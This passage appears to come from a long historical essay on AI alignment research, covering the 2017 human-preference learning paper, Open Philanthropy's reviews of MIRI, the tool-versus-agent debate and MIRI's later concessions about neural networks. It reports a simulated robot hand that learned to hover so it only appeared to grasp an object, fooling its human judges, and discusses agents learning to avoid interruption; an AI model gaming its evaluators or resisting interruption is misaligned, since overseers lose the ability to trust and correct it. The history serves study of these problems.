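Ngo credits Christiano with being right about prosaic AI but thinks he framed the choice too narrowly. Both Christiano and MIRI treated a deep understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building a safe AI from scratch, when someone might instead use it to make neural networks safe after others had built them. In 2018 Christiano also argued that AI progress would speed up gradually rather than in one sudden jump, which put him closer to Hanson than to Yudkowsky.

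### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues tested a way to train an AI toward a goal that nobody has written down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* was a joint project of OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in December 2015, and DeepMind, where Legg and Jan Leike worked on it. The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

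1. The agent, a neural network, acts in a simulated world. At first its actions are random.
2. The computer shows a person two clips of the agent's behavior, each a second or two long. The person picks the one that looks closer to what they want, or says that the clips are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behavior that people pick. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.

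The predictor gives a score to every moment of a clip. If the scores for two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model assumes that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

If the predicted rewards for two clips total R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is about 73 percent. If the person picks the second clip, training adjusts the predictor's weights to raise R₂ and lower R₁. Christiano and colleagues also trained several predictors at once and, to avoid wasting questions, asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most.

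The method needed human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its world. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned to run or balance nearly as well as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the agents did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on several games but better on the driving game *Enduro*, where people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. The best-known result was a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. This was a small example of teaching a machine a goal that its makers could recognize but had no formula for.

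It also ran into the problem Yudkowsky had described. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the people judging the clips approved. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. That kind of fix works as long as people can still tell, with some help, that something has gone wrong.

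Other researchers had already trained agents from human comparisons on much smaller problems, so the idea was available before 2017, but the 2017 experiment depended on recent work. It used reinforcement learning methods that John Schulman at Berkeley and researchers at DeepMind had published in 2015 and 2016, and deep networks had not learned Atari games until 2013. The method later became a standard step in training chatbots, and critics now disagree about whether it mostly made AI safer or mostly sped up its development.

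DeepMind's own safety research was just beginning. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of MIRI's paper on the shutdown button, studied how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They proved that one common learning method could already be interrupted this way and that another needed only a small change. In late 2017 Leike, Legg and six colleagues released a set of small grid-based games for testing whether learning agents behave safely. According to Fortune (2017), their aims included finding out how to turn off a dangerous AI and how to prevent unintended side effects. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, told the podcast host Hsu that the early work on human feedback used simulated robots hopping around or finding their way through mazes. Legg's technical safety team struggled to recruit, and Ngo remembers that it mainly hired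 people without a traditional machine learning background. Most machine learning researchers at the company did not take general AI seriously enough to want the job.

### Where the authors came from

Several of the people who began this research came from the rationalist community, but MIRI's staff did almost none of it. Christiano and Legg had both taken part in LessWrong. Leike had studied under Hutter and in 2016 wrote a paper with two MIRI researchers about idealized agents that learn to predict one another. Steinhardt had posted on LessWrong, and he and Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky in person before they wrote *Concrete Problems*. These researchers kept the older discussion's worry about misdirected goals but dropped the demand for proof.

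The earliest work had no connection to the rationalist community. Szegedy's group started from a puzzle about image networks, and Russell's group built on an idea of his from 1998. Several of the other authors came to safety through machine learning, and Schulman and Olah would have been studying neural networks regardless of the institute's opinion of the technology.

| Work | Authors and affiliations | Known ties to the rationalist community |
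|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples (2013) | Szegedy and six colleagues, from Google, New York University and the University of Montreal, among others | None |
| *Concrete Problems* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues | Amodei, Olah, Dan Mané (Google Brain); Steinhardt (Stanford); Christiano (Berkeley); Schulman (OpenAI) | Christiano: LessWrong and MIRI. Steinhardt: LessWrong and effective altruism. Amodei: effective altruism |
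| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel, Russell (Berkeley) | None |
| Interrupting learning agents (2016) | Orseau (DeepMind); Armstrong (Oxford and MIRI) | Armstrong: LessWrong and MIRI |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | Christiano, Amodei (OpenAI); Leike, Miljan Martic, Legg (DeepMind); Tom Brown | Christiano and Legg: LessWrong. Leike: a paper with MIRI researchers. Amodei: effective altruism |
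| Grid-based safety tests (2017) | Leike, Legg and six colleagues (DeepMind) | Legg and Leike, as above |

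## 2012–2024: Outside reviews and the institute's changes of course

In 2016, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems*, reviewed MIRI's mathematics for Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much money to give the institute. They were unimpressed by most of what they read. MIRI had heard similar criticism in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky warned that its theory would probably turn out to be irrelevant and that relying on an untested theory was dangerous.

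### Tools and agents

People repeatedly asked GiveWell, Karnofsky's charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, advised donors not to give to it for the time being. His best-known objection relied on a distinction between tools and agents. He called Google Maps a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can follow, change by adjusting the settings, or ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result without asking.

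Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software ran as a tool or easily could, so people should expect advanced AI to work that way too. A tool has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to trick its user. A clever enough tool might even help researchers work out how to build a safe agent, which would make earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would pursue its own goals and had published almost nothing to explain why.

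Karnofsky also doubted that proof could do what the institute wanted. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that an AI was Friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if someone switched it on. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove that a system is secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had proved the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had asked for proof because tests could not show how a much more capable AI would behave. Karnofsky replied that untested proofs also fail, and that complex plans usually go wrong without feedback along the way.

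He also criticized the organization itself. He saw little evidence that its staff were unusually rational, as they seemed to believe, and thought they spent most of their time on things other than AI or its theory, such as writing LessWrong posts and training people in rationality. MIRI gave a similar account in its 2024 strategy update, which described its main aim from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities, including the rationality community. This supports Open Philanthropy's version of the institute's early history over the one MIRI gave its donors in 2025.

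Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that the phrase "explain the result to the user" hides most of the difficulty. Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions, and a tool might propose a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer that nobody could check. Its designers could require it to choose explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, but a tool could follow that rule and still do harm. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

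Yudkowsky thought that people building a tool AI would need much the same skills as people building a Friendly agent. He also denied that tools were the obvious default, since cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the driver and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. People had proposed many "obvious" solutions to the danger of AI, and he listed well-known researchers, including Hassabis, who had not proposed tool AI.

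Both men turned out to be partly right. The first widely used language models answered questions and left the user to decide what to do, as Karnofsky expected. Companies then let such models write and run code on their own because waiting for a person is slow, which was Yudkowsky's point about cars and trading programs. But neither of them was thinking about trained neural networks, where nobody writes in an instruction to act or a mathematical statement of the AI's aim. Karnofsky assumed that a programmer could leave out the instruction, and Yudkowsky challenged him to state the aim in mathematics so that Yudkowsky could point out the error.

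### Five papers and a grant

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which found MIRI's work so hard to assess that it set up a special review. For the review, MIRI chose the five results from the previous 18 months that it considered most noteworthy, though Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's addition to the proof-checking program HOL.

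Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) read each of the four papers MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI presented the remaining result, logical induction, in person and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

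Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was the clear exception, and its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Together, the five results were about what the advisers would expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. Most advisers did not think solving MIRI's problems was crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

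The judgment about deep learning looks right in hindsight, since the most capable AI systems a decade later are neural networks. The judgment of quality is less certain. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its staff. If that was correct, the reviewers' reaction is weak evidence about how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers also had a research agenda of their own, published that June, though Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most favorable to MIRI.

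Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It made the grant mostly for reasons other than the five results. MIRI had worked on the problem when few others did, and had described it in detail as early as 2001. Few people were qualified to judge MIRI's research, so the reviewers could have been wrong. Open Philanthropy also wanted some researchers to look for ways that standard approaches could fail.

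Open Philanthropy had another reservation about MIRI. It believed that MIRI's way of writing and speaking had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, MIRI may have slowed safety research on neural networks by putting off the people best able to do it, whatever it believed about the technology. Open Philanthropy gave no examples and did not estimate how many researchers this affected. It also credited MIRI with inspiring and helping other people who were doing useful work.

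The award was MIRI's largest grant to date (MIRI, 2016). The next year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger one of $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half of MIRI's budget (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers were still skeptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy was now more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That was enough to justify the grant because it was willing to fund work that was unlikely to succeed.

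### Dewey's odds

Dewey published his own view of agent foundations in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some mistakes in an advanced AI's design could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 25 percent chance that a mature theory of agent foundations would apply to the first advanced AI systems.

His main reason was the lack of precedent. MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning, derived from a few principles, and Dewey could not find a case where anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. The closest thing was AIXI, which engineers did not seem to have applied, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him they found it inspiring. In theory, someone might describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's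 ideal predictor, but Dewey doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network worked or where it would fail. A practical approximation might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

The theory had also won over few AI researchers, so Dewey lowered his figure to about 20 percent. He took seriously the possibility that they had misjudged it because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He thought something like this had happened with decision theory, where a few philosophers who had studied MIRI's work closely rated it highly while the profession mostly ignored it. But AI researchers had taken up other ideas from MIRI, such as corrigibility, so he did not think awkward communication explained their lack of interest in this one.

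Dewey was about 75 percent confident that other safety research was more promising, especially "learning to reason from humans," an approach he took largely from Christiano. Machine learning usually rewards a program for its final answer, and the program works out its own way of getting there. In Dewey's alternative, people would train it to reason in steps that match human examples or that people approve of. It could then reach a terrible decision only through steps that people had endorsed. The program would also learn to notice unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them and ask for help.

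MIRI worried that a small error in an AI's goal could be fatal. Dewey borrowed Christiano's reply that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they do not want it to kill them. If it understands them well enough to ask before doing anything drastic, people can correct its remaining errors. Dewey also expected less advanced systems to fail in informative ways, so attentive researchers would find out if they needed a deeper theory. He conceded that an AI far more capable than people might be hard to build this way, that some failures would appear only in very capable systems, and that researchers had done very little work on the approach.

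Taking the alternatives into account, he put the chance that agent foundations would significantly help people build safe AI at about 10 percent. He still wanted it funded, because nobody else was likely to do this research and a 10 percent chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe was worth some money. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this.

Soares replied that Dewey had summarized MIRI's case fairly well but had made it sound too strict. He did not expect advanced AI to need flawless code or a literal proof of safety, so he was demanding much less than Yudkowsky had in 2008. He worried about early design choices that are hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, which marks the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision, made in the early 1970s, was still causing security holes more than 40 years later. He thought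 that if an AI project failed, its team would most likely either be unable to make the AI capable enough or see plainly that it was unsafe and not know how to fix it.

Later language models learned from human writing and human judgments, so they resemble Dewey's alternative more than an agent that searches for proofs. But companies also train them with rewards for correct final answers, a method he wanted to avoid because nobody has to endorse the reasoning that leads to the answer.

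### "What if" machine learning succeeds

MIRI began moving toward machine learning before Open Philanthropy finished its review. In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, MIRI (2016) announced that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on a new agenda. MIRI did not mention AlphaGo in the announcement, but wrote that recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be "very powerful and general".

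In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked what would happen if techniques like those of 2016 led to general AI. They divided the difficulty into two parts, giving a learning system the right objective and keeping it from doing harm when the objective is slightly wrong. They listed eight problems. One was how to get a system to make more of something, such as burritos, without resorting to odd cases such as tiny burritos that are cheaper to make. Another was how to tell a system not to try too hard.

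The researchers used the story about the Army's tanks to pose a new problem, which they called inductive ambiguity detection. In the story, "say yes if there is a tank" and "say yes if it is cloudy" fit all the training photographs equally well. A good classifier, shown a tank in sunshine, would detect that its training had not settled the question and ask its operators. The researchers wanted guarantees about how often such a system would be wrong and how many questions it would ask, since one that asked about everything would be safe but useless. A year later Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues used a rough version of this idea to choose which clips to show people.

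In informed oversight, a person trains a program by judging what it produces. If the program writes stories, the judge may not be able to tell whether it copied them. The program should therefore also produce a report with whatever the judge needs to know. Training it to write a useful report is difficult, because it is unclear why a program rewarded for the judge's approval would learn to report its own plagiarism. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object in 2017 was a simple case of a program exploiting what its judges could not see.

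Both problems closely resemble ones in *Concrete Problems*, and MIRI thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussing its list with them. For a few months in 2016, MIRI and its critics worked on much the same questions, but with different means of answering them. Open Philanthropy noted that Taylor was the only person at MIRI with much practical experience of machine learning, and the agenda aimed mostly at a better theoretical understanding of learning systems. In August, MIRI (2016) expected only "modest progress" on the agenda that year, but predicted that the mathematicians who stayed on the older problems would make advances as important as those of 2015.

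MIRI turned to another program in 2017. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives its clearest reason for not working on present-day systems. Soares wrote there that even major progress in making them more robust would leave advanced AI of the same kind "too opaque to align in practice". Yudkowsky had made the same objection in 2008. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch's agenda had taken neural networks as given, at least for the sake of argument, and asked how to make them safer, but by 2018 MIRI wanted to replace them.

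### Research in private

MIRI's new program sought an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps. MIRI wanted a method that would work on as wide a range of problems but be transparent from the beginning. It did not expect to beat neural networks on speed or cost, and Soares warned that its methods would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon. The researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. This let MIRI hire engineers as well as the unusual mathematicians it had depended on. In 2017 MIRI had set a goal of adding ten researchers over the following two years, but by its 2018 fundraiser it had a net gain of only two.

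Soares described the purpose of both the old and new work as "deconfusion". He gave the example of a ten-year-old who asks why infinity plus eight is still infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too, but a student today can learn the concepts worked out since. He thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI at a goal. He valued logical induction because it made researchers a little less confused about probability in mathematics, even though no machine learning researcher was using it.

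Soares avoided the forecast error of 2008. He pointed out that evolution had produced human minds without understanding them, and thought that AI developers could reach general AI by trial and error in the same way. He worried that a network trained hard toward one target might end up pursuing another, just as evolution selected people for having descendants and people invented birth control. MIRI now saw the success of neural networks as a reason to hurry, but it was hurrying to find a substitute for them.

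MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares's main reason was that a theory of safe AI might help people build unsafe AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower limit, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but never faster, so publishing it can do no harm. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat by itself, but researchers used it to develop the methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble. Its staff also reported that they thought more freely in private, because they no longer avoided ideas that might turn out to be dangerous.

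Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get criticism from other scientists, and would reduce the benefit of helping researchers elsewhere. He still thought it would speed up the work overall. He also wrote that MIRI was no longer trying to influence the machine learning field, since others concerned about AI were already doing plenty of that. As a result, some of the people who had thought about the problem longest largely withdrew from discussion with the field just as safety research on neural networks was getting started.

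The closed program lasted about three years. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares as saying that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. One problem was that they were moving too slowly for how soon they thought general AI might arrive. Some of the staff left, and a few stayed to try to rescue the work.

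Outsiders have little evidence for choosing among Soares's three explanations, because MIRI never released most of the research. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute avoided feedback, and keeping the research secret reduced that feedback further. MIRI did report the failure plainly to its donors, who could not have discovered it themselves.

The failure did not bring MIRI back to neural networks. Its leaders remained as pessimistic about other people's proposals and said their next direction was unlikely to resemble the ones popular elsewhere. Individual researchers had more freedom, though. In 2020 MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI through methods like those already in use. Work on agent foundations also continued. That year Scott Garrabrant introduced a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its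 surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of reasoning for agents whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one.

### From research to advocacy

MIRI announced a new priority in January 2024, after a year and a half without a newsletter. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described it as "broad public communication and policy change". MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. In May, MIRI (2024) set out a communications strategy whose stated objective was to shut that development down.

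MIRI reduced its technical research but did not stop it. In December 2024 a member of its communications staff wrote in a thread by Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI had a new team working on the technical side of AI regulation and was doing "much less" alignment research than before. A year later MIRI told donors that it still supported a small amount of alignment research in-house. Its plans for 2026 covered communication and governance but not agent foundations, the institute's main work from 2013 to 2016.

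MIRI's budget grew about fourfold during this period, and much of the growth came from Open Philanthropy, despite its strong reservations. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 it provided $4.38 million of the roughly $7 million that MIRI raised.

| Year | Spending | Main focus at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Agent foundations |
| 2016 | $1.8–2 million (projected) | Agent foundations, with a machine learning agenda from May |
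| 2020 | $7.7 million, the highest of 2019–2024 | Private research on an alternative to gradient descent |
| 2022 | $5.4 million, the lowest of 2019–2024 | Reorganizing and looking for a new strategy |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Public communication and policy |
| 2026 | About $8 million (projected) | Public communication and policy |

The table also shows that MIRI did its best-known mathematics on less than $2 million a year. It spent several times that each year on the private program, from which it published almost nothing.

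When MIRI appealed for $6 million in late 2025, a reader asked which past projects had succeeded, which had failed and what each had cost. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking only for himself, called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. He thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. He could not give costs for individual projects. He said MIRI preferred donors who would pay for a series of experiments, most of which would not work out.

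## 2021–2026: What the institute's people concede and what they dispute

By 2021 MIRI had given up on its private search for an alternative to gradient descent, and OpenAI's GPT models, neural networks trained to continue text, were improving quickly. Readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum began asking MIRI's people whether they had been wrong about neural networks. Over the next five years the answers ranged from a plain yes to the claim that it had never mattered. Most were comments in long threads or remarks in interviews, and critics often present them as broader admissions than they are.

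### What Yudkowsky has admitted

In a written conversation in 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that the GPT models were some evidence for Amodei's view of AI, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of them. Amodei's view seemed to him close to Christiano's. But he did not believe that enlarging the same design to 300 trillion weights and training it on 10 trillion samples would be enough to match a person's performance. That would be about 1,700 times as many weights as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion.

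Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky could not think of any in particular. He said that on his model of the future he was not supposed to know such things, apart from rare flashes of predictability. The answer is candid, but it makes his theory hard to check, because almost nothing that happens before general AI can count against a theory that implies almost nothing about that period.

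The best-known admission is from March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yudkowsky told the podcast host Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers would not get all the way to general AI. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the network design behind the GPT models. He said that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected this approach to go, and that people ought to notice when that happens and say oops. Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and Yudkowsky said yes.

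Transformers were introduced in 2017, so the forecast about stacking them that Yudkowsky took back came at least nine years after the 2008 essays. One LessWrong commenter nevertheless cited the interview as proof that he had thought neural networks wouldn't work. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had argued early that networks would keep improving as they got larger, asked for the passage. The commenter then added the quotation, which is about transformers specifically.

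Yudkowsky did not concede that transformers would be enough, either. In a TED talk that spring, he made what he called a wild guess that AI smarter than humanity was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away. In 2011 he had guessed that about ten insights were missing, each the size of those in Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning. The units differ, but he clearly thought much less was missing than before. His opinion of the technology had hardly changed. He told the TED audience that nobody understood how these systems worked, and that people nudged enormous tables of numbers toward better performance until the systems inexplicably started working.

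Yudkowsky also has an account of how he was wrong, according to a LessWrong commenter who finds it misleading. Hanson expected AI to come from many small improvements, and Yudkowsky expected it to come from a few deep insights. In Yudkowsky's account, deep learning is even further from Hanson's view than his own was, since a short training procedure that produces chatbots seems to need even fewer insights than he expected. The commenter thinks deep learning contradicted both men in different ways, and this seems right. The learning procedure is simpler than Yudkowsky expected, but it needs the enormous quantity of content that Hanson had stressed and far more hardware than the ordinary two-gigahertz processor Yudkowsky had in mind in 2011.

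### Bensinger's two bets

Rob Bensinger made the fullest concession of anyone on MIRI's staff. In a LessWrong discussion from about 2021, a critic argued that MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost heavily. Bensinger replied that this was "straightforwardly true in two different ways", and distinguished a forecast from a decision.

Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky did not predict that neural networks would be a big deal. He expected other methods, neither symbolic nor based on neural networks, to reach milestones such as beating people at Go. MIRI decided to try to invent a kind of AI that would be easier to align, because its researchers thought nobody could align systems built by deep learning. They thought the attempt would probably fail but was worth making because so much was at stake.

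The mention of Go fits a secondhand account. In 2023, a LessWrong reader asked what had changed Yudkowsky's mind about neural networks. Another reader guessed that it was AlphaGo, because they had once heard a former MIRI employee describe the staff watching the match and Yudkowsky being surprised. The timing is at least consistent with this, since MIRI announced its machine learning agenda two months after the match.

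Bensinger did not accept that the second bet had taught MIRI anything about deep learning. He wrote that MIRI would have lost an important bet if it had predicted that neural networks would be too opaque to align and been wrong. He was as pessimistic as ever about aligning them, and he asked the critic how the machine learning of 2021 could lead to a good outcome.

The critic argued that what a neural network learns depends mostly on its data, so developers can limit its power by limiting its training environment. On this view, an AI trained only on Atari games would be harmless, but one trained on the whole internet might not be. The critic proposed that researchers raise AIs inside closed simulations, work out which circuits in the human brain produce empathy and altruism, and build and test copies of those circuits in the simulations. The goal was AIs about as well aligned with people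 as people are with one another, and the critic thought achieving it should be an emergency project even if the risk of disaster was only 1 percent.

Bensinger agreed that AI as well aligned as a human being would remove nearly all of the danger, but he didn't think anyone would manage it in time. He imagined the first developers of general AI would have a few months to a few years to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world, and he saw the study of empathy as work for the calmer period afterward. The two of them agreed that they differed on whether copying human altruism into a machine is much harder than building general AI by deep learning. Another reader thought reverse-engineering human altruism might take years rather than decades.

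In the same exchange Bensinger wrote that, given enough time, people could achieve basically any practical goal in computer science, "including robustly aligning deep nets". He thought the problem was solvable but the deadline was too close. That makes it awkward for MIRI that it spent the years after 2012 on other things, since an early start matters most when time is the main constraint. The point is not decisive, because he was talking about unlimited time, and a few more years of work by a small group might have changed very little.

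### Gwern on the timing

Gwern does not work for MIRI, but he had read Yudkowsky's essays as they came out and had followed neural networks more closely than most LessWrong readers. In a 2023 comment he wrote that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. By Gwern's account, Yudkowsky objected mainly that they were black boxes, insanely difficult to make safe enough to trust with human-level power. Gwern wrote that Yudkowsky was wrong about when they would succeed, as was "pretty much every other LWer at the time" who had looked at the subject.

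Gwern defends that mistake by saying that the neural networks of 2008 were astonishingly unimpressive. He was interested in them himself, because the human brain is a neural network, so some neural network must be capable of general intelligence. But even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who enthusiastically promoted his own laboratory's work, had nothing better to show than a win in a handwritten-digit recognition contest.

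A reader replied by citing a lecture Hinton gave at Google in 2007. Hinton had stacked layers of shrinking size until only a few dozen units remained, added the same stack in reverse, and trained the whole network to reproduce the picture it was given. Because the middle was so narrow, the network had to find a compact description of the picture. This stage needed no labels, so Hinton could use a great deal of data. A small ordinary network then learned to turn the compact description into the name of the character in the picture. The reader remembered this as the first real leap in decades. Someone who followed the research could therefore have seen something promising in 2007, although it took confidence to extrapolate from that to general AI.

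By Gwern's count, everyone except Legg was wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and Legg was right partly for bad reasons. He expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s half because computers were getting faster and half because he was excited about discoveries in neuroscience, most of which DeepMind later abandoned. Gwern includes Amodei among those who were wrong, and takes him to have thought in 2013 that neural networks would have no particular goals and could easily be confined to answering questions by looking things up and reasoning transparently. On this account, MIRI's critics did not see the future clearly either.

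But calling it an error of timing understates it. Another LessWrong commenter concluded that Yudkowsky believed general AI could only come from a design its makers understood, whether they had copied the brain in detail or devised the design themselves. Yudkowsky's essays support both readings. He predicted only that nobody would succeed *soon* by copying what they did not understand, but every scenario he planned for involved makers who understood their design. Timing also matters a great deal in choosing what to research, because someone who expects neural networks to succeed in fifteen years has far more reason to work on their safety now than someone who expects it to take fifty.

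A commenter who identified with the neural-network side replied to Gwern that "if no other paradigms ever had a chance", it does not help much to say that Yudkowsky merely thought other kinds of AI would be safer. Gwern answered that Yudkowsky had consistently thought neural networks could work someday and that this would be bad. He said he had noticed their success earlier than Yudkowsky only because he was reading the deep learning literature more closely. He did not argue that a safer design had been within reach.

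The commenter had changed their own mind sometime between 2010 and 2014, for a technical reason. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can get stuck at a setting of the weights where every small change makes things worse, although a much better setting exists elsewhere. Researchers considered this a major obstacle when networks were small. It mostly stops being a problem in networks with many more weights than the task requires, because some direction nearly always still reduces the error. The commenter also came to see gradient descent, with a few simple tricks, as a reasonable approximation of Bayesian inference. Yudkowsky's preferred model of good reasoning was Bayesian, so on this view neural networks were already doing roughly what he wanted an AI to do, but in a form nobody could read.

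A later LessWrong discussion raised another reason to doubt that any rival method could have stayed readable. A spam filter can use simple calculations that a person can inspect, but systems that transcribe speech or recognize objects need larger tables of numbers and quickly become opaque. If the complexity of the task causes much of the opacity, a Bayesian program for the same task would also have been hard to read. The Bayesian network for rain and wet grass is transparent partly because it has only three probabilities. Nobody has tested this properly, because nobody has built a rival system that does what a large neural network does.

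### A recollection withdrawn

In January 2026, a forum user called Yarrow withdrew the claim that Yudkowsky still favored symbolic AI in about 2015 or 2016, years after deep learning had taken over image recognition. The claim came from Yarrow's memory, and many people have repeated it.

The earliest version, a 2023 LessWrong question apparently by the same person, was tentative. It described a Facebook discussion from sometime between 2014 and 2017 in which, as the writer recalled it, Yudkowsky said that deep learning's success was a reason to update, but that neural networks were still not the royal road to general AI. The writer also thought Yudkowsky had leaned toward symbolic AI, but remembered this less clearly. Later versions dropped the doubt. In one, Yarrow reported having an exchange with Yudkowsky around 2017 in which Yudkowsky said that symbolic AI would lead to general AI and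 deep learning wouldn't. During MIRI's fundraiser in late 2025, Yarrow dated the exchange to 2015 or 2016 and used the story to argue that Yudkowsky had swapped one theory for the other without ever explaining why.

Another user called the claim made up and quoted *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, where Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect symbolic systems to become generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon". Someone else asked Yarrow to find the post. On January 18, 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, Yarrow added corrections to several of these statements. The exchanges had been with both Yudkowsky and Bensinger, between about 2016 and 2018, and Yarrow had misremembered important details, so the recollections are unreliable.

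The correction removes the evidence that Yudkowsky ever preferred symbolic AI in the deep learning era. That evidence had always fit badly with what he wrote in 2002, 2007 and 2008. But the correction does not show that in 2016 he expected deep learning to produce general AI. His remark to Fridman and Bensinger's account are better evidence on that question, and both suggest that he didn't.

The mix-up is easy to understand, because someone who divides AI into deep learning and symbolic AI will mistake a skeptic of the first for a supporter of the second. As one commenter pointed out in the same thread, people use "good old-fashioned AI" for anything from logical deduction on symbols to everything that isn't deep learning. The broader meaning also covers programs that reason with probabilities, programs that write other programs, evolutionary methods and several kinds of statistical learning.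 Bensinger placed Yudkowsky's hopes somewhere among these other approaches. In the discussion about spam filters, another critic of MIRI accepted a similar correction about Lenat's Cyc project and said they would not want to claim falsely that somebody had approved of it.

### "Never a crux"

Yarrow had also asked a question that does not depend on the recollection: if deep learning changed nothing in MIRI's argument, why not? Collier had raised the same point in her review that autumn. Sabien replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, stressing that he could not speak with authority for Yudkowsky or Soares.

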